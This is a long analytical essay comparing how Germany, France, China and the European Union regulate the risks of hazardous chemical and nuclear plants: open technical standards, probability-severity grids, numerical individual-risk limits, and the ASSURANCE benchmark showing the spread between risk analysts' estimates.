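Germany's practice of regulating by technical standard was upheld as constitutional in a dispute about a nuclear reactor. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". In 1972 the authorities granted a first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued, and an appeal court thought parliament should have set more specific criteria for such a dangerous technology.

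In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court compared three phrases that a legislature might use to set a safety standard. "Generally recognised technical rules" are easy for a court to establish but lag behind new developments. The "state of the art" moves faster and is harder to establish. "Existing scientific knowledge" goes further still, and the judges thought this open wording protected people better than a fixed standard because it would grow stricter as knowledge improved. They wrote that rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety". Chemical plants have to meet the "state of safety technology", which is closest to the second phrase.

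The Court then dealt with what it called residual risk. The Act did not permit an operator to cause damage, but it did permit a licence when nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the consequences, the lower it had to be. Farmer expressed the same idea as a curve. Officials, who could adjust safety measures more easily than parliament, had to decide how much risk to accept.

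Rybski describes the consequence for citizens. As long as the law on nuclear energy meets the conditions in the judgment, everyone has to accept the remaining risk as part of living in a society. The doctrine is controversial, but the Court has applied it consistently. (The Kalkar reactor itself never went into operation, and its site is now an amusement park.)

The Court held that the legislature could choose between precise and open terms, and that it had good reasons for the open ones here. The judgment would therefore not prevent the German parliament from setting a numerical limit, but parliament would have to answer the Court's practical objection that fixed rules become outdated.

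### The case against a number, and the reply

Germany had no numerical safety goals for its reactors either, although analysts calculated the frequency of core damage as part of periodic safety reviews. In *Quantitative safety goals as a basis for decision making*, Berg (2008), of Germany's radiation protection office, explains this reluctance by arguing that applying a rigid criterion means ignoring how inaccurate the methods are and leaves no room to weigh an activity's benefits. Results also mean little without the assumptions, models and data behind them, which makes it difficult to compare two plants. Because a bad result may lead to expensive changes or closure, analysts must resist tailoring their figures to the goal. Berg still sees a use for numbers, since he thinks risk assessment is hard to use without some idea of what is tolerable, but he prefers a target to a boundary.

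A published probability of death is also hard to reconcile with the Court's distinction between causing damage and being unable to rule it out. If a million people each face a risk of 10⁻⁶ a year, one will die each year on average, and a government that writes the figure into law seems to have approved that death. The same people would face the same risk if the government had published a distance instead, but the risk would be less visible.

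The main objection to the German position is that nobody can choose a scenario without judging how likely it is. The Kommission für Anlagensicherheit makes such a judgement openly when it tells planners to ignore bursting tanks and the rupture of very large pipes, because these are "too improbable" at a plant that meets the state of safety technology. It based its standard hole size on decades of operating experience and a national register of accidents. It also assumed average weather, although bad weather triples the distance for chlorine.

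For phosgene, a very poisonous gas, the commission assumed a hole of 15 millimetres, citing the design of such plants and experience with them, and got a distance of 1,440 metres. The standard hole would have given 2,468 metres, far beyond the commission's highest distance class. The smaller hole may well be justified, but the reason has to be that large leaks are rarer at phosgene plants.

Experience also tells us little about rare accidents. If 1,000 tanks have operated for 30 years without one bursting, a statistician could conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly frequency of bursts is below about 3 in 30,000, or 10⁻⁴ per tank. At that frequency, neighbours could face a risk well above the Dutch limit.

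The Danish Environmental Protection Agency argues that a regulator who considers only representative accidents in effect denies that larger ones can happen. It suggests connecting the two approaches by basing the distance on the farthest-reaching accident with a frequency above about 10⁻⁵ a year. Any one accident typically affects a tenth or a hundredth of the area around the plant, so someone at that distance would face a risk from it of 10⁻⁶ a year or less. A German distance could be translated into a Dutch one in this way if someone estimated how often the hole appears.

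The German method still has a practical advantage, because anyone can check the size of a hole but not a failure frequency. Its distances are not exact, though, since the commission warns that other programs may give different results. Germany and the Netherlands both rely on a convention, but the Dutch one contains an explicit frequency that a critic can dispute.

### Toulouse

On 21 September 2001, about 300 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded in a warehouse at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse. The blast killed 31 people, injured thousands and damaged homes across the city. The factory had opened on the outskirts in the 1920s, and the city had since grown around it.

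French inspectors had until then worked much as the Germans do, choosing reference accidents and restricting new building within their reach. At AZF those accidents were mainly releases of toxic gas, and none involved the warehouse that exploded. The restrictions also did not protect people who already lived nearby. To protect them, the state would have to strengthen or buy their homes. It could not afford to do so everywhere a conceivable accident might reach, so it needed to know which accidents were more likely.

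After Parliament passed a law on 30 July 2003, operators had to estimate the probability, severity and speed of possible accidents in their hazard studies, according to the French environment ministry. This requirement does not fix the omission at AZF, because an analyst who fails to list an accident won't estimate its probability either.

### Five classes of probability

The ministry's *Arrêté du 29/09/05* (2005) created a scale of five classes, each with a description in words and a range of yearly frequencies.

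| Class | Meaning | Frequency a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | Common: may happen several times in the plant's life | Above 10⁻² |
| B | Probable: may happen once in the plant's life | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| C | Improbable: has happened somewhere in the industry | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| D | Very improbable: has happened, but precautions have since made it much rarer | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| E | Extremely improbable: possible in theory, but unknown in practice | Below 10⁻⁵ |

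An operator may place an accident on the scale using words, numbers or a mixture of the two. If it is unsure which of two classes applies, it must choose the less favourable one. It may count a safety measure only if the measure works, acts quickly enough, and is regularly tested and maintained. A French company can therefore get credit for extra safety equipment, which the Dutch standard failure rates do not allow.

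The classes are less demanding than a risk limit because an analyst only has to get the order of magnitude right. But in a note to the scale, the ministry calls it unsuitable for very rare events at a small number of installations, or at installations undergoing technical or organisational change, and both exclusions would apply to frontier AI.

Severity also has five classes, based on how many people outside the plant an accident would reach. An accident is "disastrous" if more than 10 people are in the zone where it would kill at least 5% of those exposed, more than 100 where it would kill at least 1%, or more than 1,000 where it could cause irreversible injury. These thresholds fall roughly tenfold with each lower class. In the mildest class, "moderate", lethal effects do not extend beyond the site.

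France's zones, like Germany's, depend on physical thresholds, but the two countries set them differently. France puts the start of irreversible injury at 3 kW/m² of heat and a pressure wave of 0.05 bar, while Germany uses 1.6 kW/m² and 0.1 bar. Germany is therefore stricter about fires and France about explosions. The Danish agency suspects that the countries either disagree about what causes harm or are inconsistent between types of accident.

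### The grid

The prefect, who represents the state in each French *département*, judges a hazardous plant by placing every possible major accident on a grid of 25 cells, set out in the ministry's *Circulaire du 29 septembre 2005*. A cell marked "no" means the risk is too high, and one marked "reduce" means the operator must lower the risk where it reasonably can. Both labels are numbered, and a higher number means a higher priority.

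| Severity | E | D | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous | New site: no, unless extra safeguards; existing site: reduce 2 | No 1 | No 2 | No 3 | No 4 |
| Catastrophic | Reduce 1 | Reduce 2 | No 1 | No 2 | No 3 |
| Major | Reduce 1 | Reduce 1 | Reduce 2 | No 1 | No 2 |
| Serious | Accepted | Accepted | Reduce 1 | Reduce 2 | No 1 |
| Moderate | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Reduce 1 |

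If any possible accident at a proposed plant falls in a "no" cell, the prefect presumes that the risk is too great and asks the operator to change the design. The operator of an existing plant gets a deadline to propose improvements. If an accident remains in a "no" cell after that, the government may close the plant by decree, unless further measures can move the accident out within a set time.

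In the "reduce" cells, the operator must adopt every safety measure unless its cost is disproportionate to the benefit. The British duty is similar, but it exempts a measure only if the cost is "grossly" disproportionate.

Like Farmer's curve, the grid is applied to one accident at a time, so an analyst might avoid a "no" by splitting an accident into several less frequent ones. The ministry's partial remedy is that if more than five accidents are in "reduce 2" cells, the prefect treats the plant as if it had one in a "no 1" cell. For example, a catastrophic accident with a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year is in class C and therefore "no 1". Split into ten equal parts, it becomes ten class D accidents, which trigger the rule. Split into five, it becomes five class D accidents with a frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁵ each, and the plant passes. The ministry presents the rule as a partial allowance for uncertain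 probabilities, and it works better for that than for preventing splitting.

The Danish agency finds that the French grid reflects aversion to large accidents in almost the same way as the Dutch and Flemish lines, which have a slope of −2. That is true of the boundary below which the prefect asks for nothing more, but the boundary of the "no" cells mostly has a slope of −1 and steepens only for disastrous accidents. France is therefore risk-neutral over much of the range where it refuses plants.

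The Dutch limit applies to a place, whereas the French grid applies to an accident and takes account of how many people are exposed. Suppose one person lives beside a French plant, where an explosion with a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year would have a 50% chance of killing them. The individual risk is 10⁻⁴ a year, 100 times the Dutch limit. On the grid the accident is "major" in class C, so the operator must look for reasonable improvements but may keep running the plant. If many people lived there, the same explosion would be in a "no" cell. The grid gives most weight to the size of the accident and does not require adding up the total risk to any one resident.

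The grid is also an instruction to prefects, not a statute, and the Ministère de l'écologie did not publish it in the official journal of laws. The ministry later collected its instructions on hazard studies in a single circular without adding new ones.

### Buying the houses

The 2003 law's second instrument is the technological risk prevention plan, which the prefect draws up for the area around the most hazardous existing sites. The plan can ban new building and require owners to strengthen their homes. The state may expropriate homes where a fast-developing accident could kill at least 5% of the people exposed. In the next zone, where such an accident could kill at least 1%, owners may be able to require the municipality to buy their homes. The state, the operator and the local authorities share the cost, and they may pay for extra safety equipment at the plant instead if that is cheaper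 than buying the homes.

An accident's speed matters because people can leave before a slow one reaches them. The ministry counts an accident as slow only if emergency services would have time to protect everyone outside the site. A tank fire that takes hours to spread may therefore require an evacuation plan, whereas an explosion would require demolition.

The danger zones are circles around the source because, as the Danish agency notes, the French method ignores wind direction and speed. Two families at the same distance from a chlorine tank are therefore in the same zone, even if the wind blows towards one of them five times as often. A Dutch contour would extend further towards that family.

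The prefect also considers probability when deciding which accidents to include in the plan. The prefect may leave out an accident in class E if its low probability depends on a passive feature, such as an earth wall, or on at least two technical safeguards, any one of which could fail without moving the accident out of class E. Like Germany, France thus ignores some very rare accidents when it plans land use, but it states the frequency and makes the operator show that the accident is that rare.

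## China: numerical limits for hazardous chemical plants

A new chemical plant in China may not expose a school, a hospital or a housing estate with 100 residents to a yearly risk of death above 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than a third of the Dutch legal limit. The limit for existing plants is ten times higher, and the authorities can move or close a plant that is too near its neighbours. China moved from prescribed distances to these limits in less than a decade, and its drafters studied foreign criteria.

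### From distances to probabilities

In March 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations that require hazardous chemical plants and large stores to keep prescribed distances from sensitive places. The later numerical standard was meant to put this duty into practice, according to Swords and Liang (2020), in *How China is establishing a new COMAH system*. (COMAH, "control of major accident hazards", is the British and Irish name for the rules that implement the European Seveso directive.)

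The first numerical limits came in August 2011, when the State Administration of Work Safety, then the regulator, published Order No. 40, *危险化学品重大危险源监督管理暂行规定*, its interim rules on major hazard sources. The order capped individual risk at 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year for schools, hospitals, government offices and large stadiums, and at 10⁻⁶ a year for residential areas, hotels and shopping centres. For societal risk it used an F-N graph with three regions and the English abbreviation ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Risks in the top region were unacceptable except in special circumstances. In the middle region, the company had to weigh the costs and benefits of further measures. This scheme closely resembles that of Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

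Only the more dangerous sites had to calculate these risks. The order grades each site with an index:

R = α × (the sum, over all chemicals, of β × amount held / threshold amount).

The factor β depends on the chemical and is 4 for chlorine and 20 for phosgene. The factor α rises from 0.5 to 2 with the number of people living within 500 metres.

Suppose the invented plant from the first section holds 20 times the threshold amount of chlorine, and the 100 villagers live within 500 metres of it. Then R = 2 × 4 × 20 = 160. An R of 100 or more puts a plant in the highest of four grades, so the company must hire a licensed assessment agency to calculate individual and societal risk. If nobody lived within 500 metres, R would be 0.5 × 4 × 20 = 40, which is in the third grade, and the company's own engineers could assess the site without calculating probabilities.

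As Swords and Liang point out, the order did not explain how to do the calculation. An industry standard, *AQ/T 3046—2013* (2013), defined both measures and the F-N curve. In May 2014 the administration announced trial criteria for production and storage installations. Yunnan province's *云南省危险化学品生产（储存）企业安全风险分级指导标准* later listed them among the references for companies grading their own risks. The national standards commission scheduled a permanent standard in December 2014. After a public consultation in 2017, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the standards commission issued it in November 2018 as GB 36894-2018.

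### The limits for each kind of place

Every technical provision of the standard, SAMR's *Risk criteria for hazardous chemicals production unit and storage installations* (2018), is compulsory. Like the Dutch decree, it uses location-based individual risk. Swords and Liang give the limits:

| Protected place | New, rebuilt or expanded plant | Plant already in service |
|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive, such as schools, hospitals and nursing homes | 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year | 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year |
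| Important, such as museums, temples, prisons and embassies | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Class I, such as housing with 100 or more residents | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Class II, such as housing with 30 to 99 residents | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Class III, such as housing with fewer than 30 residents | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The villagers near the invented plant run a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, and with 100 residents their village is in Class I. China would let the plant keep running if it already existed, but would not let anyone build it there now. Dutch limits on individual risk would allow both. If one villager moved away, the village would drop to Class II and a new plant would easily meet the Chinese limit.

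The limit on individual risk therefore depends on how many people live together. The standard allows a new plant to expose a family in a hamlet of 20 people to 33 times the risk it allows for a family on a large estate. The Dutch make a similar exception for scattered houses, but China varies the limit across the whole scale. This makes the limit hard to defend in the usual way, as treating everyone equally. The classes look more like a rough way of controlling societal risk, which the standard also limits separately.

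The class of a residential area also depends on how SAMR counts homes. It counts low-rise housing as a whole settlement but buildings of four storeys or more one at a time. For example, 200 households in small houses are in Class I. If they lived in ten four-storey blocks, each with 20 households and 60 residents, every block would be in Class II and the limit for a new plant would be ten times higher. Only the societal criterion would account for all 200 households living side by side.

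The 2018 standard tightened some limits and loosened others compared with the 2011 order, which had set the same limits for old and new plants. For a large estate, the limit fell from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ near a new plant but rose to 3 × 10⁻⁶ near an existing one. For a school near an existing plant, it rose tenfold. The change probably reflects how many Chinese plants already stood close to homes, since a limit that most of them failed would have been hard to enforce.

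### Where the figures came from

The drafters came from a national safety research academy, a chemical safety association and a university in Nanjing. Like the Dutch, they started from the death rate of the healthiest age group. Swords and Liang put this at 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ a year in China, for children of about ten. The drafters then multiplied it by a coefficient for each kind of place. Working backwards from the limits gives the coefficients they must have used:

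- 3 × 10⁻⁷ is about 0.08% of the base rate.
- 3 × 10⁻⁶ is about 0.8%.
- 1 × 10⁻⁵ is about 2.8%.
- 3 × 10⁻⁵ is about 8.3%.

The Dutch figure is 1% of a lower base rate, about 10⁻⁴. Here too, the drafters could have chosen the coefficients to reach figures they already had in mind. The strictest Chinese limit appeared in the 2011 order, seven years before the standard, but research for the standard had begun by 2010, so the derivation may be as old as the limit.

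The standard cites two European documents, the Irish guidance on land-use planning around major hazards and the comparison of European criteria that Nijs Jan Duijm wrote for the Danish Environmental Protection Agency. The drafters also consulted environmental officials in Hong Kong and people who had drafted similar policies in Singapore. They took the structure from abroad, including location-based individual risk and an F-N graph with three regions, and adjusted the numbers to Chinese death rates and to existing plants.

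Swords and Liang report that the drafters considered China's standards for societal risk lower than the Dutch and higher than the British. By "lower" they must have meant less strict, because at 50 deaths the Dutch group-risk line is 500 times lower than the British criterion. The Chinese boundary of the unacceptable region should therefore lie between the two, but could be close to either.

China has also changed whose deaths count toward societal risk. The 2013 industry standard counted both workers and the public. The 2018 definition mentions the public and the employees of surrounding companies, so it seems to leave out the plant's own workers, as Dutch policy does.

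### How a company works out its distance

A companion standard, SAMR's *Determination method of external safety distance for hazardous chemicals production units* (2019), converts the limits into distances. It has three methods, only one of which uses probability.

For a plant with explosives, the analyst assumes the worst case, in which the largest quantity that could explode at once does so. The analyst converts that quantity to an equivalent mass of TNT and calculates how far the pressure wave travels. The distance for schools and Class I housing extends to the point where the pressure falls to 2,000 pascals (0.02 bar), which does practically no damage to buildings. The threshold is 5,000 pascals for Class II and 9,000 for Class III. German planners use 0.1 bar, five times the strictest Chinese value, but they assume a smaller accident.

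A plant that holds at least the threshold amount of toxic or flammable gas must calculate its risk. The analyst selects the equipment to study, lists possible leaks, assigns each a frequency, models the fire, explosion or gas cloud, and adds up the results at each point on the map. This produces a set of contours, one for each limit. A new plant must have no school or large estate inside its 3 × 10⁻⁷ contour and no Class II housing inside its 3 × 10⁻⁶ contour. The analyst then combines the risks with the population distribution to draw the F-N curve.

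Every other plant keeps the fixed distances in older standards. China has therefore added probabilities to its system of distances without replacing it.

The second route covers more sites than the 2011 order did, because any plant above the gas threshold now has to calculate its risk, whether or not it has neighbours. It also adds up the risk from all of a company's hazardous installations, which the Dutch do only at the largest sites. The method does not apply to ports, pipelines or filling stations.

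Swords and Liang compare the companion standard with the Dutch manual for risk calculations. The companion standard lists typical leak frequencies, but in an "informative" annex, which ordinarily means that analysts may use other values. The Dutch prescribe both the leak frequencies and the software. The Chinese limit for new plants is about three times stricter than the Dutch one, but two analysts assessing the same plant could get results that differ by more than a factor of three just by choosing different leak frequencies.

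### When a plant exceeds the limit

Order No. 40 forbids a site to exceed its limits and requires a company that does so to take measures to reduce the risk. It names fines only for procedural failures, not for exceeding the limits. A company that skips the assessment and then misses the deadline to correct this must stop production and may be fined 20,000 to 100,000 yuan. An agency that issues a false certification loses its licence and shares liability for any harm.

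The State Council's 2011 regulations provide the stronger power. If an existing plant or large store is too close to protected places, the local authority must set a deadline for fixing this and may require the company to change or stop production, move, or close. The national standard now defines the distance for plants that handle gas, so exceeding the individual limit can lead to closure.

The response to societal risk is milder. A company whose F-N curve enters the unacceptable region must improve safety immediately, and one in the middle region must do so as far as practicable. The 2011 order ruled out accepting a risk in the unacceptable region, but the standard, as Swords and Liang describe it, does not.

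### Tianjin and Xiangshui

On 12 August 2015 a warehouse for dangerous goods in the port of Tianjin caught fire and exploded twice, the second time with the force of about 430 tonnes of TNT. The explosions killed 173 people and destroyed 304 buildings. According to Swords and Liang's chronology, China had by then had numerical limits for almost four years and trial criteria for over a year, and a national standard was already scheduled. The accident may well have sped this work up and given it political support, but it did not start it. Its role therefore seems smaller than Swords and Liang claim when they treat it as the shock that made change unavoidable.

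A limit would also have done little to prevent the Tianjin accident. The operator stored more than its permit allowed, failed to keep incompatible goods apart and broke existing distance rules, and officials had approved the operation illegally. Order No. 40 did not cover hazardous chemicals in port areas, and the 2019 method does not either. That method also lets an analyst ignore an ammonium nitrate explosion if the site stores the chemical separately. At Tianjin, the fire reached ammonium nitrate that should have been better separated from other goods.

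In March 2019, when the national standard was four months old, waste that a chemical company had long stored illegally caught fire and exploded in Xiangshui, Jiangsu province. The explosion killed 78 people and destroyed much of the surrounding industrial park. The authorities had fined the company six times between 2016 and 2018, and after an accident at a nearby plant, inspectors had found 13 significant problems at the company, yet it stayed open. A calculation based on typical leak frequencies would not have counted a hidden store of waste. The standard is also not intended for judging the risks that chemical companies in a park pose to one another.

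### What is known about enforcement

After the Xiangshui explosion, Jiangsu said it would close 579 chemical companies and nine chemical parks in 2019. It had more than 6,000 such companies, and an earlier proposal would have cut the number to 1,000 by 2022. In neighbouring Shandong, officials evaluated 6,094 companies and shut down more than 1,500. A trade journal that Swords and Liang quote estimated that about a fifth of all Chinese chemical companies had closed within a year, though output fell by only about 5% because most of the closed companies were small.

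These closures show the government was willing to act, but they are weak evidence that it enforced the limits. The closures followed provincial plans that also covered pollution and the modernisation of the industry. Swords and Liang think the plans worked because local inspectors no longer had to judge each case, whereas enforcing a risk limit requires calculating each site's risk. They don't say how many plants were measured against the limits, or give an example of one that closed because a school lay inside its risk contour.

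For everyday supervision, the Ministry of Emergency Management told local regulators in *危险化学品生产储存企业安全风险评估诊断分级指南（试行）* (2018) to score companies out of 100 and sort them into four colours. A company is red, the most dangerous grade, if it scores below 60 or if its plant was never properly designed and has had no later check of its design. The score can help an inspector decide where to go first, but it can't be compared with a yearly probability of death.

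Published research gives little help in judging whether plants comply. *Study on lockage safety of LNG-fueled ships based on FSA* applies the 2011 limits to ships that run on liquefied natural gas and pass through a lock, although the regulator wrote them for chemical sites. National accident figures do not settle the question either. The State Council reported 16.7% fewer accidents with 30 or more deaths in the first eleven months of 2019 than in the same period of 2018, but that could mean five accidents instead of six, and the figure covers more than chemical plants.

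## The European Union: one directive without a common number

The Dutch limit, the French grid and the German distances all implement the same European law, the Seveso directive. It requires every member state to keep hazardous plants away from homes but sets no distance or probability, so each government decides how far is enough. Since the 1990s, officials and consultants have tried several times to bring the national criteria closer together. They have produced guidance, common accident scenarios and a shared vocabulary, but have not agreed on a common number.

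### What the directive requires

The European Community adopted its first directive on major industrial accidents in 1982, six years after a chemical plant contaminated Seveso, a town north of Milan, with dioxin. The directive was replaced in 1996 and 2012. The current version, Seveso III, sorts sites into a lower and an upper tier by the amount of dangerous substances they hold. According to a summary by Umweltbundesamt (2019), Germany's environment agency, every operator must have a policy for preventing major accidents. In the upper tier, the operator must also write a safety report and an emergency plan for the site, and the authorities must have an emergency plan for the surrounding area.

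The 1996 version of the directive introduced land-use planning. Article 13 of *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) now requires "appropriate safety distances" between hazardous sites and homes, public buildings, recreational areas and, as far as possible, major transport routes. At existing sites, additional technical measures only have to prevent the risk from increasing. Article 24 allows the Commission to develop guidance on safety distances, but this guidance is not binding.

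National laws did not always fill the gap. The Ecologic Institute studied how six member states had implemented the land-use article of the 1996 directive and found that Spain, Italy and England had copied the article into their own law almost word for word.

The Union left the method open so that each state could follow its own history and social and cultural values, but this means any government can face the complaint that its rules are laxer or stricter than its neighbours'. A common limit would probably also have cost some states far more than others. France and the Netherlands both spent public money on buildings that stood too close to plants. A common European safety distance would have determined how many such buildings each country had to deal with, and countries whose cities had grown around their factories would have paid the most.

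The EU also had no neutral method to choose. Setting a limit on the probability of death would have required German planners to estimate failure frequencies, which they have avoided doing. Prescribing a standard leak would have required the Dutch to give up the risk contours on which their limit depends.

### Guidelines and shared scenarios

The Commission began with advice, *Guidance on land use planning as required by Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1999). A technical working group wrote it, Porter and Christou edited it, and a committee of the national authorities endorsed it.

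The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, then wrote more detailed guidelines. *Land Use Planning Guidelines in the Context of Article 12* (Christou, Struckl and Biermann, 2006) also defined a technical database of accident scenarios and risk data for judging whether a plant is compatible with its surroundings. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission adopted the guidelines on 7 June 2007. The Centre had also surveyed all 25 member states and studied the Netherlands, Italy, France, Germany and the United Kingdom more closely. It published those five countries' good practices in a companion volume, which it described as purely informative and unsuitable for guidance or normative purposes (Joint Research Centre, 2008). Years later it published the *Handbook of scenarios for assessing major chemical accident risks*, mainly for states that had no settled approach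 of their own.

These documents bring the inputs of a risk assessment closer together and leave the verdict to each state. They do ask for consistency, which is harder than it sounds when methods differ even within one country. A Danish report of 1989, which the Danish Environmental Protection Agency reviews, proposed two ways to judge a plant. One was a limit on individual risk of 10⁻⁶ a year. The other used no risk calculation and gave points to the safety barriers between a fault and an accident. Each point stood for a reduction in frequency by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If a fault could occur once a year and might lead to a death, the plant needed barriers worth 14 points, which gives

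(√10)⁻¹⁴ = 10⁻⁷ a year.

For any single accident, the points were therefore ten times stricter than the numerical limit. They could be less strict than the limit for a plant with ten or more possible accidents, because they applied to each accident separately.

Some specialists also wanted a common criterion. In 2005 the risk consultant V. M. Trbojevic proposed a unified set of criteria for the Union, but the directive that governments adopted in 2012 did not include one.

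By 2009, a few European states that already calculated risk in the Dutch way had converged on similar criteria, mostly for individual risk. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency concluded more broadly that year that European practice had converged on an individual risk of 10⁻⁶ a year and on the line 10⁻³/N² for accidents that kill many people. But it also found significant differences in the criteria and in how states carried out the analysis, and its own account of seven countries supports that finding better. Germany did not use probabilities, and Britain's published criterion for societal risk was far looser than the Dutch line.

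### Dangerous goods on the move

The lorries, trains and barges that supply chemical plants cross borders, so the Commission had a stronger practical reason to seek common criteria for transport than for the plants themselves. It hired DNV, a Norwegian classification and consulting company, to find out whether such criteria were feasible, and DNV delivered its report in March 2014.

*Harmonised risk criteria*, an August 2016 DNV article, presents one consultant's case for common criteria. The consultant argues that different national criteria lead to different restrictions on dangerous goods, which hamper trade without a consistent effect on safety, and that people in different countries may not get equal protection. Nobody had measured the cost. The consultant pointed out that the European chemicals industry was worth €551 billion, so even a small loss of efficiency could be expensive. That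 is a reason to measure the cost, but it doesn't show how large the cost is.

DNV reviewed the criteria of member states, other regions and other industries, found that none was clearly the best, and combined the strongest features into one system. Its core was the ALARP test, according to the report's summary, reposted by the Italian publisher Certifico (2018). Unless a risk was exceptionally high by one of the other criteria, an authority could restrict transport only if the benefits of the restriction outweighed its costs, or if it was part of good operating practice. DNV took the test's name from the British duty but left out the word "grossly", which tilts the British test towards safety.

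DNV concluded that harmonised criteria were feasible as guidelines but not as rigid rules. The consultant anticipated the objection that states would use the same terms but still decide differently, and that analysts would have to do extra work to show that their studies fitted the common scheme. He answered that states that try to harmonise at least learn why they differ.

The outcome was close to what the sceptics expected. Experts spent three years on a set of guides, including the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk management framework for inland transport of dangerous goods* (2018), which the agency released for a voluntary test phase. The guide reproduces DNV's diagram of three regions, from acceptable to unacceptable, but gives no values for the boundaries, so users have to decide for themselves what is acceptable. Instead of numbers, it gives five principles, including that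 a decision should not lower existing safety or shift risk onto others without control.

The European Union Agency for Railways also refers to design targets for technical systems, which are legally binding and the same throughout the Union. Manufacturers sell these systems across borders, and governments can share a target for equipment without agreeing on how close people may live to a hazard.

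Around the same time, the European Maritime Safety Agency wanted to know how other industries decide what is safe enough. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015) covers aviation, road and rail transport, nuclear power, chemical plants, offshore oil and gas, and healthcare. It found more differences than similarities in the kinds of criteria, the principles behind them and the values. Even the term "risk acceptance" was contentious, because British and American regulators dislike its implication that the people exposed to a risk have agreed to it.

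DNV's *Risk criteria* (2017) states that a numerical criterion is ultimately an organisation's own judgement of what is acceptable, and that technical advice can guide this judgement but not determine it. If that is right, consultants could give the Commission a coherent scheme, but only governments could set the numbers, and they had no strong reason to give up their own.

### Similar outcomes from different numbers

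Whether the lack of a common number does harm depends on how it affects land use and risk around the plants. Ale compared Britain and the Netherlands in 2005 and found that criteria with the same numerical value can mean different things because their legal, historical and political settings differ. One in a million, for example, is a limit in the Netherlands but only the lower boundary in Britain. Yet the two countries ended up with very similar land use and levels of risk, which surprised him.

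Two features of the national systems make this less surprising. British companies have a legal duty to keep reducing risk far below the upper boundary, whereas Dutch companies seldom go below their limit, so actual risk levels in the two countries could be similar, somewhere between the two limits. British planners also divide the land around a hazardous site into zones, with one boundary at a yearly risk of one in a million, although HSE defines the harm differently from the Dutch.

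The finding is good evidence that national differences matter little between two countries that both calculate risk and have experienced regulators, but not more widely. DNV's consultant also said that Dutch criteria look much stricter with no corresponding difference in actual risk, but cited Ale for it, so this is not a second confirmation. Similar outcomes also weaken the case for a common number as much as the case against one, because if the Dutch and the British already run similar risks, a common number would require little change from either country and make neither much safer.

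### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Between 1998 and 2001 the European Commission funded ASSURANCE, a benchmark that tested risk calculations. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams analysed the same ammonia store. The teams came from HSE, DNV's British office, and institutes in France, the Netherlands, Italy, Greece and Finland. The Joint Research Centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory coordinated the work.

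The store was real, but its owners wanted it to remain anonymous, so the coordinators changed the surroundings and weather in its description and put more people nearby. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a loading station for lorries. All the teams received the same documents and could visit the site once and send questions. Each then identified the hazards and calculated the risk with its own methods. They also analysed a shared list of eleven accidents, so that the coordinators could compare the steps of the analyses as well as the final results.

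Six teams estimated probabilities. The seventh counted how many independent failures had to coincide before an accident could happen. The results of the six, or of those whose figures were comparable, differed widely:

| Result | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Average radius of the 10⁻⁵ contour | 125 m | 1,310 m |
| Average radius of the 10⁻⁶ contour | 820 m | 1,676 m |
| Distance at which a burst pressurised tank would kill 1% of people, in unfavourable weather | 570 m | 3,800 m |
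| Size of accident that happens once in 100,000 years | 20 deaths | 2,000 deaths |
| Yearly frequency of a rupture at the lorry loading arm | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ |

If a Dutch planner kept homes outside the 10⁻⁶ contour, the area without homes would be 2.1 square kilometres by one team's estimate and 8.8 by another's. But every team that calculated a societal risk curve found that the store exceeded the Dutch line, which allows 10 deaths at a frequency of once in 100,000 years.

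Some of the spread came from misunderstandings. The teams' estimates of how often a ten-inch pipe would rupture ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year, a factor of 20,000. They had assumed pipe lengths between 10 and 900 metres, and some had allowed for the pipe being idle most of the time. The coordinators asked them to repeat the calculation for 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year, and their estimates then differed by only a factor of six. For most other equipment, the repeated estimates still differed by a factor of 10 to 100, because the teams used different databases, chose different figures from the same database, or considered different causes of failure.

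The loading arm was an exception, with estimates that still differed by a factor of 14,000. One team had split the accident into four causes: a mechanical rupture, a lorry moving too soon, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. Standard data existed only for the rupture, so the team had to guess the other three, and these guesses accounted for most of its estimate. Without that team, the range would have been a factor of 40. But its estimate was not obviously the worst, since drivers do sometimes pull away with the hose attached, and the standard figure may not have covered that.

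The physical side of the calculation was no more certain. The teams' estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate from the water if a ship's tank burst ranged from 8% to 60%. The teams also disagreed about what it meant for the refrigerated tank to fail catastrophically. Some assumed that the whole tank vanished at once, others that the steel wall broke while the surrounding concrete wall held, and one that 40% of the roof gave way. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty. They attributed much of the rest to the analysts' judgement, and recalled an earlier benchmark in which the teams' results differed by much more than their stated error ranges.

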